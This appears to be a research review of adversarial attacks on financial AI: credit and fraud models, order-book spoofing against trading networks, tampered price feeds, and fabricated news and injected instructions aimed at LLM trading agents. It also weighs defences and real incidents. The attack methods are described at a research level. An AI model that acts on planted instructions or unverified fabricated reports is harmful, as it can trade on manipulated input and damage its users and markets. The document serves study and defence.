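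Even these attacks may have allowed implausible lies. The team rescaled each numeric field to run from 0 to 1 and, in the gradient sign attacks, let the attacker move it by 0.1. The dollar equivalent for income depends on the highest income left after the team removed implausible values from the raw data, which included an income of $8.7 million. If incomes ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could overstate theirs by $25,000, in data where the median was $64,000. The attacks also changed income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although raising income without changing debts must lower the ratio. The team acknowledges that its attacks do not fully reflect such rules, or the checks that lenders make.

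### Where adversarial training carries over and where it does not

After adversarial training against the fast gradient sign method, the transformer in the lending study had an AUC of 0.980 under that attack, compared with 0.901 on unaltered applications. A model should not judge altered applications more accurately than unaltered ones. According to Niewzwaag and colleagues, the attack shifts the changeable fields by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. The attack also seems to have altered only bad loans, because the share of good loans that the models recognised did not change. If so, signs of tampering would reveal a bad loan. An applicant who lied by a different amount might not leave the same signs.

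Training a model against either the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent, which are closely related, also protected it against the other. It did not protect against *salt-and-pepper noise*, which sets some values to their minimum or maximum without using a gradient. Under this noise, models trained against either gradient attack had AUCs of 0.852 to 0.861, no better than the 0.855 to 0.864 of undefended models. Training on the noise helped against it but not against the gradient attacks.

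Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. After this training, the transformer had an AUC of 0.979 under the gradient sign attacks, 0.917 under DeepFool and 0.875 under the noise, and its performance on ordinary applications barely changed. The same pattern appeared in data from Prosper, another lending platform.

Salt-and-pepper noise made all three models predict more defaults, so an applicant would have little reason to use it. It raised the logistic regression's predicted defaults from 17,453 to 18,817, whereas projected gradient descent lowered them to 16,118. The protection's failure to carry over to this noise is therefore better evidence about careless or corrupted data than about fraud, but it does show how narrow the protection can be.

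Adversarial training helped much less in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) than in the lending study. Baviskar attacked a small neural network for credit scoring and lowered its AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. After adversarial training, the AUC under attack was 0.666, recovering only about a tenth of the loss. The benefit may have been smaller because this attack altered good and bad loans alike, so signs of tampering would not by themselves have revealed a bad loan.

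### Fragility under economic stress

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested whether attacks do more damage to credit models when the economy is in trouble. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and volatile periods using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, and trained a separate gradient-boosted decision tree model on each group. The same attack lowered the AUC by 0.045 for the calm-period model and by 0.088 for the volatile-period model, 1.97 times as much.

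This is weak evidence that stress makes models more fragile. Both models had an AUC of 1.0 before the attack, and perfect prediction of who will repay a loan is not credible. Baviskar attributes the perfect scores to how easily the sampled fields separate good loans from bad. A more likely cause is *leakage*, meaning that the data included information recorded after the lender's decision, such as repayments. Simonetto and colleagues warn that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data have this flaw. A model that relies on leaked fields could be fragile in ways that a usable model is not.

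Other measures in the same study differ on whether the attack harmed the calm-period or the volatile-period model more. If a lender flags the riskier half of loans, the attack raised the share of bad loans missed by 1.4 percentage points for the calm-period model and 4.1 points for the volatile-period one. If it flags only the riskiest tenth, the increases were almost equal, at 4.3 and 4.1 points. The attack also changed the SHAP explanations of the volatile-period model more. But accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for the calm-period model and 38 for the volatile-period one, and the study's estimate of expected loss rose by $334 per loan in calm periods and $320 in volatile ones. That estimate is the loan amount multiplied by the model's own predicted probability of default, so it also rises when an attack makes good borrowers look risky and does not measure the money a lender would lose.

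The attack was also poorly suited to decision trees. A tree's output stays constant until a field crosses a threshold, and then jumps. Baviskar estimated each slope by changing a field's value by 0.0001, which would usually cross no threshold and give a slope of zero. A search designed for trees might do more damage in both periods and give a different ratio. The US economy was not in recession in either year, so the study compares calm and volatile stock markets rather than good and bad economic times.

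### Companies that write their own inputs

A company that files misleading accounts has much better access than a loan applicant, because it writes the figures itself and the formulas that investors use to look for fraud are often public. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) worked with accountants and a lawyer to model such a company in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*. The company tries to report higher earnings per share while lowering its M-score, a widely used linear formula that combines eight accounting ratios. A score above −1.78 is a sign of possible manipulation.

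The goals of raising earnings and lowering the M-score conflict. The M-score's largest weight, 4.679, applies to profit not backed by cash, as a share of the company's total assets. Reporting extra profit worth 1% of assets, with no extra cash, therefore adds about 0.047 to the score through that ratio alone. When the team used projected gradient descent to raise earnings, the M-score usually rose too, and when they used it to lower the M-score, earnings usually fell.

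At each step, their own attack gives the most weight to whichever goal is lagging. To respect the structure of the accounts, it carries every change to an item through to the totals above it. Most of the permitted changes also alter two items together, as when a company records a fake sale and the money the customer supposedly owes. The team tested the attack on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. It met both goals in 49% of reports with changes of up to 5% per item, and in 66% with changes of up to 20%. Projected gradient descent on the average of the two goals never met both in more than 4% of reports.

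An attack met both goals if it raised earnings and lowered the M-score by any amount. With changes of up to 40%, the M-score fell by 15.5% on average, so many companies would look less suspicious but still be flagged. For example, a company's score would fall from −1.50 to about −1.75, still just above the warning line.

Raff and colleagues consider a 66% success rate low compared with the rates for attacks on deep networks. They attribute this to the small number of ratios in the formula, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to shift the score. But success means something different for the two kinds of attack, so the rates are not directly comparable.

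### Do deep models do worse than trees and linear models?

The evidence does not show that deep models are generally less robust than simpler ones on financial records. The lending study provides the most direct comparison because it tested all three models with the same data and attack budget. Projected gradient descent lowered the AUC of the logistic regression by 0.042, the transformer by 0.037 and the ordinary neural network by 0.029. The transformer did worst under DeepFool, but the ordinary network again did best.

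None of the other studies settles the question. The CAA papers attacked only deep networks, which caught between 0% and 53.6% of bad loans under attack, so the choice of network can matter a lot. Fok's group tested a linear model and a random forest but no deep network. A fairer test would train all three kinds of model on the same loans and attack them under the same rules. CAA's genetic search could carry out these attacks because it needs no gradient and works on trees as well as networks.

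Much of the evidence comes from attacks that need access a real applicant lacks. The attacks on the logistic regressions and neural networks used the model's parameters, except for the salt-and-pepper noise and CAA's genetic search. The genetic search still needs the model's output for thousands of altered records, and Baviskar's attack on trees needs a score for every small change to every field. An applicant usually gets one decision and no score. Only the company filing its own accounts would realistically have everything its attack required.

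Defences have been tested in similarly artificial ways. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions. These benchmarks leave out human checks, for example. Simonetto and colleagues point out that researchers have proposed several measures of how noticeable a change to a record is, but have not compared any of them with human judgement.

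Card fraudsters may need less inside knowledge than loan applicants because they can try many times. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for this situation using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program must balance trying new kinds of transaction against repeating those that have already worked. The attack was effective against two fraud-detection systems on three datasets and needed much less knowledge than competing attacks. In real use, each declined payment could get a stolen card blocked, so the number of failures before the first success would matter as much as the final success rate.

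## What happens when a trading system is fed manipulated data?

In experiments, small changes to price data or a short false news report can make a trading model predict or do what an attacker wants. Researchers have shown this many times for single models, but they have much less evidence that the attacker would profit or that a real market would move.

Trading models are unusually exposed because outsiders can add to their input by placing orders or publishing text.

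### The order book and spoofing

For each stock, an exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of outstanding offers. Most entries are *limit orders*, which are offers to buy at or below a stated price or to sell at or above one. Suppose the best offer to buy is for 1,000 shares at $9.00, and the best offer to sell is for 1,000 shares at $9.02. Each order stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. Meanwhile, other traders use both orders to judge supply and demand.

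A trader can manipulate the data a trading system receives by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them, which is called *spoofing*. For example, someone who wants to sell might first place large buy orders just below the market price to suggest strong demand. Spoofing has been illegal in the US since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, compare spoofing to an adversarial perturbation designed by hand, and they used gradients to design one automatically. Their targets were models that they had trained on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model received one minute of data and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. The data consisted of one number for every hundredth of a second,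 the average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares $s_i$ on offer at each price $p_i$:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i} .$$

In the example above, this average is $9.01. If an attacker offers to buy another 1,000 shares at $9.00, the average falls to about $9.007, because more of the shares in the order book are now at the lower price. The extra demand therefore enters the model as a small fall in price. An attacker who did not know how the model summarised the book could easily push the average the wrong way.

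### Sending false orders through a simulated book

An attacker's order can affect many later data points because it stays in the order book. Goldblum's team built a simulation that adds each false order to every later snapshot that includes its price. When a trade occurs at that price in the historical data, the simulation treats the order as filled and removes it. The attacker can backpropagate through the whole simulation to calculate how an order placed now would change the prediction at the end of the minute. The attacker could add only whole shares at the ten best prices on each side, and needed enough capital to pay for every order, up to $100,000.

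On Ford shares, the attack cut an ordinary neural network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. Its orders required about $24,000 of capital on average and added only 0.4% to the number of shares in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by just 3.4 percentage points. A linear model's accuracy fell less under the attack, from 34.7% to 16.7%. The attack barely worked on Nvidia, which traded less often than Ford and at about $180 a share, compared with Ford's $9. Adding even a few Nvidia shares changed the average too much to allow fine adjustments.

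The attacker's average cost was less than $1, excluding fees. Few of the false orders led to a trade within the minute, and when one did, the price was about as likely to rise afterwards as to fall.

Without an attack, these models predicted prices with 34% to 37% accuracy, only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Goldblum and colleagues point out that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, so low accuracy does not make the test unrealistic. But the models had little skill for an attack to remove, and their accuracy fell sharply partly because the attacker had the model's parameters, the correct answer and the whole minute of data in advance.

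A more realistic version of the attack used a universal perturbation, a single sequence of orders prepared on past data to produce a chosen prediction. The team designed it on a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model, and tested it on new Ford data. A sequence designed on the ordinary network fooled an LSTM, a type of network built for sequences, in 40.5% of cases and the linear model in 11.9%. These percentages cover only cases where the model's original prediction was correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted. The sequences resembled spoofing, with orders alternating between the buy and sell sides of the order book.

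The other traders in this test could not react, because their orders came from historical records. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated a small market in which they could, with 40 investors and a *market maker*, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. An attacker using the fast gradient sign method cut the market maker's average profit to 67% of its usual level, but a trader placing random orders cut it to 71%. The attacker also lost money on average, which suggests that fooling another trader is much easier than profiting from it. The market maker followed a fixed rule instead of a learned model, so the experiment is better evidence about the economics of manipulation than about brittleness.

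### Altering the price feed

An attacker who controls the data feed can mislead a trading program without placing any orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker is a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into a broker's systems or the connection to a trader. The attacker adds one prepared pattern to the prices the program receives, while the real prices on the exchange stay the same.

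The team trained three neural networks to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time, so their accuracy could fall further than that of Goldblum's models. The team built each pattern of price changes from 120 samples over three trading days, then tested it on the following six weeks. The pattern changed prices by about 0.02%, or less than four cents for shares that cost $141 on average. With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although prices rose in only half of the test samples. Random changes of the same size shifted the proportion of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points.

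Patterns made for one network also worked on another, with success rates of 93% to 95%, but the networks shared training data and the code that prepared their input. A rival firm's model would probably have less in common with them. The attack was weakest during a week in early February 2018 with several sharp market falls, when it was harder to make the models predict a rise.

Comparing feeds from several brokers could expose this attack, but brokers charge for data and their feeds sometimes differ even without tampering. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on clean data from almost 70% to just under 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

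### From altered letters to invented news

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House that had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 share index had lost an estimated $136 billion in value, though the fall was brief. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved, so it is unclear how much of the fall machines caused.

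Altered headlines can fool a machine even when a person would notice nothing wrong and take the same meaning from them, which makes them adversarial examples in the usual sense. Rizvani and colleagues changed headlines on a single day by swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets and adding hidden text, then fed them to a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether the news was good or bad. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at most, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). FinBERT, a language model for financial text, misjudged 67% or 99% of the headlines, depending on the kind of alteration.

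Other attacks change the meaning of the text. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make small edits to real financial news, such as changing a figure or reversing a trend. They targeted an *agent*, a program in which a language model reads information and decides what to do, in this case whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. Over 60 days of data from 2023, the attack changed 26.67% of the agent's decisions, equivalent to 16 out of 60.

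The changed decisions hardly affected the agent's return, which was 22.27% under attack and 23.50% without one. Three other attacks raised the return to between 39.86% and 52.73%, so the effect on profit over one short period was largely luck. Besides using false news, the attack added text to the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident or afraid of losses. Without access to those instructions, the attack's success rate was 23.33%, or two fewer changed decisions.

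As a defence, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had happened after similar price patterns in the past. The attack's success rate fell to 18.33% (11 of 60 decisions).

### Ten thousand decisions on fabricated news

Wang and Saxena tested a weaker attacker, who can post public messages but has no access to the agent. Their October 2026 study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The main agent was a simple 130-line program that made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It received market data, its current position, its available cash and a block of news, and was told to follow price trends. Wang and Saxena argue that a retail investor would choose something similar, since slower and more expensive agents would react too late to profit from news.

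The researchers first recorded what the agent did with ordinary news, then added a fabricated item. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares. When they repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, none changed, so chance variation in the model's answers does not explain the results.

Attacks using fabricated information succeeded 62% of the time, while injected instructions, which tell the model to ignore its rules or obey someone else, succeeded 14% of the time. A fairer figure for instructions is 16%, which excludes one type that tried to misuse software tools this agent did not have. The agent mostly kept to its assigned task, but that task was to act on news, which left it exposed to fabricated information.

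False statements of fact succeeded most often, 79% of the time, and vague claims about investors' mood succeeded least often, 51% of the time. Two short reports of scandals involving senior executives changed the agent's decision every time on all 15 stocks. A fake panel of technical indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had planned to do nothing, but only 12% of the time when it had planned to buy.

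Removing either the mention of a source or the urgent wording from one report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although its claim stayed the same. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility without checking the claim. The evidence for a drop this large is limited, however, because they tested each report in this experiment on a single stock, with five repetitions per wording.

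Wang and Saxena also mixed a false report in with as many as 240 other headlines, and the attack still succeeded every time on the three stocks they tested. But the other headlines were artificial and about the economy in general. None of them carried a denial of the false report, which a real company would probably issue within minutes.

Most of the tests understate the danger in one respect, because the false item appeared under a label marking it as adversarial. When the strongest false items appeared as ordinary headlines, four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed their decisions in 46% to 72% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 0% with the label to 46% without it. The false item's position in the feed also changed, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

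A single false report had little financial effect. The agent typically committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, but on average it finished only $30 ahead of an unattacked agent after false good news and $125 ahead after false bad news. Although the attacker controlled the trades, their profit depended on how prices moved afterwards. Over two months of repeated attacks on six stocks, agents fed good news ended up $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while agents fed bad news ended up $309 worse off.

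An attacker who also trades might profit by buying or selling ahead of the trading agents they manipulate. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) gives some evidence for this from a simulation. A trading program that learned by trial and error could add posts to a social media feed read by another trading program. In one test, the first program performed about 2.5% better when it could post than when it could only trade.

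### Defences against false news

Larger models resisted some kinds of false information but not all. Five strong attacks succeeded on average 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, which reasons before answering. The fake indicators never worked against GPT-4o, probably because they contradicted the real ones it had been given. False reports of scandals, which contradicted nothing in the data it had, still succeeded 93% of the time. Those reports had no effect on GPT-5 for the two stocks it did not own, but the fake indicators worked against it in 60% of trials.

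Splitting the work between several agents helped only in some arrangements. In a *star* arrangement, three analyst agents report separately to a fourth, which combines their views for a trader agent. This arrangement cut the attack's success rate to 9%, from 75% against a single agent. A chain of a news analyst, a risk reviewer and a trader cut it to 28%. When three analysts debated before the trader decided, the rate was still 74%. Wang and Saxena suggest that the debate made one false report look like a consensus.

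The star arrangement might also ignore true news. Without an attack, it made the same choices as the single agent on all eight stocks in the test, but only one of those choices was a trade, so the comparison cannot show whether the star would sell after a genuine report of a scandal. A filter that reads only the text might also block true news, since a false report can be worded exactly like a true one. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend measuring how often a defence blocks genuine news as well as how many attacks it stops.

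They also propose confirming reports with independent sources, relying on statements that companies have digitally signed, and limiting how much one unconfirmed report can change a position. They have not yet tested these measures. Waiting for confirmation would give up some of the speed that makes automated trading on news attractive.

### Is it brittle to believe a plausible lie?

A trading system that acts on a plausible false report is often responding reasonably to bad evidence. Unlike an adversarial example, a false report of an executive's arrest changes the evidence a person would see, so a human trader might also sell. A model that ignored such reports would fail badly when one was true.

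Acting on a report can even make sense when it is probably false. Suppose a shareholder will lose 20% if a report is true, but only 1% by selling needlessly. If the report is true with probability $q$, selling is better when

$$20q > 1 - q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\% .$$

The shareholder should then sell even if the report is 95% likely to be false, as long as the price has not already fallen. The same reasoning can explain a sudden change from 100% to 0%. If removing a source lowers $q$ from just above the threshold to just below it, a sensible trader would also switch from selling to holding.

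The agent gives too much weight to a source it has not checked. Anyone can type the name of an authority, so in an open feed the name alone should hardly affect $q$. The value of $q$ also depends on how many agents sell on such reports. If many do, people gain more by publishing false ones, and a larger share of the reports will be false.

Other failures do count as brittleness. A model is brittle if look-alike letters make it misjudge a headline that a person would read the same way. It also fails if it trusts fake indicators over real ones in the same input, because it has the evidence to notice the conflict. Wang and Saxena's study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether experienced traders would have resisted the false reports better.

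### How one error could move a market

A false report can move a market only if many traders react to it in the same direction and have enough money to overwhelm those who would trade against them. Automated traders have caused sudden falls before, as in the 2010 flash crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from the value of US shares. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting together. The crash shows that automated selling can trigger more automated selling, but it happened long before language models traded, so it doesn't show that today's agents would behave alike.

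Many such agents now trade real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers one system in which 3,505 user-funded accounts traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. If 150,000 accounts each placed a $16,000 order after the same false report, the orders would total $2.4 billion. That could overwhelm trading in a small company's shares but would be tiny compared with the US stock market. The real total would probably be much lower, since the accounts differ in size and do not all follow the same news.

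Whether the agents would react alike is partly a statistical question. If traders make independent errors, the errors mostly cancel out, but shared errors do not. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one trader's errors and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between traders. The variance of the average error of $N$ traders is

$$\frac{(1-\bar\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

As more traders join the market, the variance specific to each one averages out, but the variance they share remains. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each order that the gap between price and fair value did not explain. This part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which about 0.010 was shared among the models. For the average order of 100 such traders, the variance would therefore be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the traders were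 independent.

More capable models behaved more alike, even when they came from different companies. If so, using models from several suppliers would not be enough to protect a market. But the comparison used 21 pairs from only seven models, so the pairs were not independent and the result is less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The scenarios also varied recent price movements and analysts' views, so some of the shared behaviour may have been a sensible response to that information rather than a shared error.

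In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded in laboratory markets where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models kept prices closer to fair value than people do, but their final results varied less. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied one another less than people do, and note that nobody has tested this in live markets.

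Traders that behave alike can steady a market when the information they share is accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset and gradually replaced traders who acted at random with language models. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share grew. The team then gave every model eight comments per round, each containing a false claim that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors reached five to seven times the level with random traders alone. The test was extreme because every model saw the same false claim in every round and no one corrected it.

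In a second simulation, a single fake headline caused a crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published in September 2026, Wang and Saxena found that three recent language models each sold their whole position after reading the headline. They then put hundreds of simulated agents that made the same decisions into one market. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, because they all sold everything at almost the same time. Even without an attack, 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

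The number 400 does not apply to a real exchange, where the effect would depend on how much the agents owned and how many other traders were ready to buy. The simulation also assumed that all the agents would make the same decision, so it shows the effect of identical behaviour but not how common it is. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested individual agents and did not measure any effect on the market.

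Official bodies have warned about correlated behaviour mainly as a future risk. Ross and colleagues raise the concern that firms using similar models may act more alike and become harder to supervise, citing a December 2025 report from an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. In mid-2026, the Bank of England warned that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they might make correlated decisions.

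Existing safeguards might not react in time. US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, but the version of this rule for large stocks never took effect in 300 simulated runs with the fake headline. Two simpler controls prevented the crash caused by the headline and kept the existing crash from getting worse. One was an automatic halt that did not wait for the language model, and the other was a fixed loss limit that the model could not override. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven trading agents and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model.

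## Have such failures caused harm outside research?

The main reviews of incidents and recent US investigations of automated driving contain no road crash or financial loss traced to an optimised adversarial example, one that an attacker found by systematic search. The most direct search of incident reports dates from August 2022, so it cannot rule out a later case. Researchers have deceived real products in demonstrations. Criminals also deceive learned models, sometimes for large sums, but the documented cases involve simple tricks or fake faces. Automated vehicles have crashed or broken traffic laws with no sign of an attacker.

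### Demonstrations on products in use

Altered road signs have made the dashboards of some commercial cars show wrong information in tests, but those tests caused no crash. In a more recent demonstration, in August 2026, cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen and the company Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a surveillance camera made by Flock, which sells number-plate readers. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the pattern leaves the car visible in the footage but is meant to stop the software from flagging it as a vehicle.

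Swearingen said the test proved the pattern worked, but he gave no detection rate, and Donut Media had not yet released its video. He also said his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. He wanted to let people avoid tracking, and a surveillance camera's failure to detect a car does not put the car at risk of crashing.

An attack demonstrated on antivirus software had a more obvious criminal use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes how outsiders could take apart the antivirus product Cylance and find the list it used to avoid false alarms. Adding text from that list to a malicious file made Cylance treat the file as harmless. Spammers had used the same trick on email filters years earlier.

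### What criminals do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals have little reason to optimise their attacks because easier methods work. The team, which included security researchers from Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a later talk, Apruzzese (2023) said that the team had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. The search could have missed some, though, because a journalist describing such an incident might use neither term.

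The team then looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

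The 100 pages relied on simple changes, and some combined several. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages and cropped part of the image on 20, and the logo was blurry on 23. Other pages left out the name or the logo, or misspelled a word, as in "Passwrd". Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

Some of these pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense, since a person would still recognise the company. Criminals therefore exploit brittle models, but apparently by guesswork. Apruzzese and colleagues did not measure how much money the pages stole.

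The sample could also have missed the most successful attacks, because it contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. Optimised attacks often make a model confident in the wrong answer, and the detector would have passed such a page without sending it to anyone.

The team says the criminals choose their methods mainly because of cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable signature costs more than optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many ordinary attacks already get through.

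Real products also contain more than one model. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them:

- The first looks for automated activity, which blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
- The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
- The fourth examines the content itself, often with the kind of deep network that researchers attack.

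A spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked a post. The system may even respond differently to the same post at different times, so its responses are little help in searching for a way past it.

Defences of this kind were missing from a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues also studied. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a probability for every query. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two members of the team that used 320 queries took the full 42 days, while the one person who used 608 finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated much of its work. The number of queries, which many researchers count, is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack would take a criminal.

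### Fake faces and voices

The clearest financial loss in these accounts came from criminals who deceived a face check at a Chinese government tax office. Raff and colleagues describe how the criminals stole photographs of other people and passed the check using deepfakes, realistic computer-generated imitations that responded as a live person would. The criminals then submitted invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million, a figure Raff and colleagues take from a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article.

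*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) also mentions attackers who got past face recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate victims. The paper gives no figure for losses, and this may be the same fraud as in the previous account.

Deepfakes differ from adversarial examples because a good deepfake would probably fool a human too. The face in the tax fraud resembled the person whose identity the criminals had stolen, so the recognition model may have matched it correctly. The system failed to establish that the real person was in front of the camera, and it could have failed in the same way even if its model had resisted every small change to its input.

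Voice checks have a weakness closer to the attacks that researchers study. Raff and colleagues describe an experiment where a universal perturbation, played aloud while an impostor spoke, made a system accept the wrong speaker. The attack seemed to require a room of known size and contents and a set distance from the microphone. They do not report any criminal use of it.

Market manipulation has also caused real harm, through spoofing and the false tweet of 2013, but neither required an input optimised against a model.

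### How much access outsiders have

Many attacks in the research literature assume access that outsiders seldom get. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Outsiders had enough access to attempt a white-box attack in only 4.1% of cases, and a black-box attack in another 34.6%.

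In the survey, 36.5% of respondents said outsiders could submit no queries to their systems, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Eight of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Adding up the survey's categories shows that about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000, which would make these attacks possible against their systems.

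The survey provides little evidence about banks and cars, because only 4.8% of the sample (about 13 people) came from finance and insurance and 9.2% (about 25) from the car industry. Respondents could also report only the routes they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign needs no permission to give a car's model an input.

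### When a robust model is worth having

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies do not need adversarially robust models, because robustness usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a mistake caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The average costs per input are then

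$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p, \qquad \text{robust: } \big[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big](1-A+z).$$

The robust model is cheaper if

$$z < \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this reduces to $z < pA$. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, its accuracy must drop by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

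A robust model is easier to justify when attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues point out that a lender can often recover some money from an ordinary borrower, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, a robust model is worth losing up to 0.94 percentage points of accuracy, even when only one input in 10,000 is an attack. If one in 100 is an attack, the acceptable loss rises to almost 48 points.

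They therefore treat banks as an exception, along with governments and companies whose models many other firms use. They also expect optimised attacks to become more attractive as companies block easier ones.

For cars, by contrast, $c_a$ and $c_n$ may be similar, because missing a stop sign is equally dangerous whether a sticker or snow hides it. A robust model that misread more ordinary signs could then cause more crashes than it prevented, unless attacks were common.

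The weakest part of the calculation is $p$, the rate of attacks, which Raff and colleagues estimated from their own judgement. The rate can also change. Criminals look for profitable targets, so attacks could become more frequent within days of a weakness becoming widely known. A company would therefore have to choose its model before knowing how often the model would be attacked.

### Why the record may be incomplete

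A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened if few companies look for them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. None reported monitoring their models for adversarial attacks, and almost none had tested a model against them before release. The interviewees were freelancers recruited online, so a bank's fraud department may well be more watchful. Even there, an unpaid loan looks much the same whether the applicant was unlucky or had searched for the answers that would win approval.

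Investigators who suspect an attack may not be able to prove it. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain how the 100 phishing pages were made, and that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. Later statements that there is no evidence of such attacks often rest on the same work. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about network intrusion detection systems, but cites Apruzzese's team rather than a new search.

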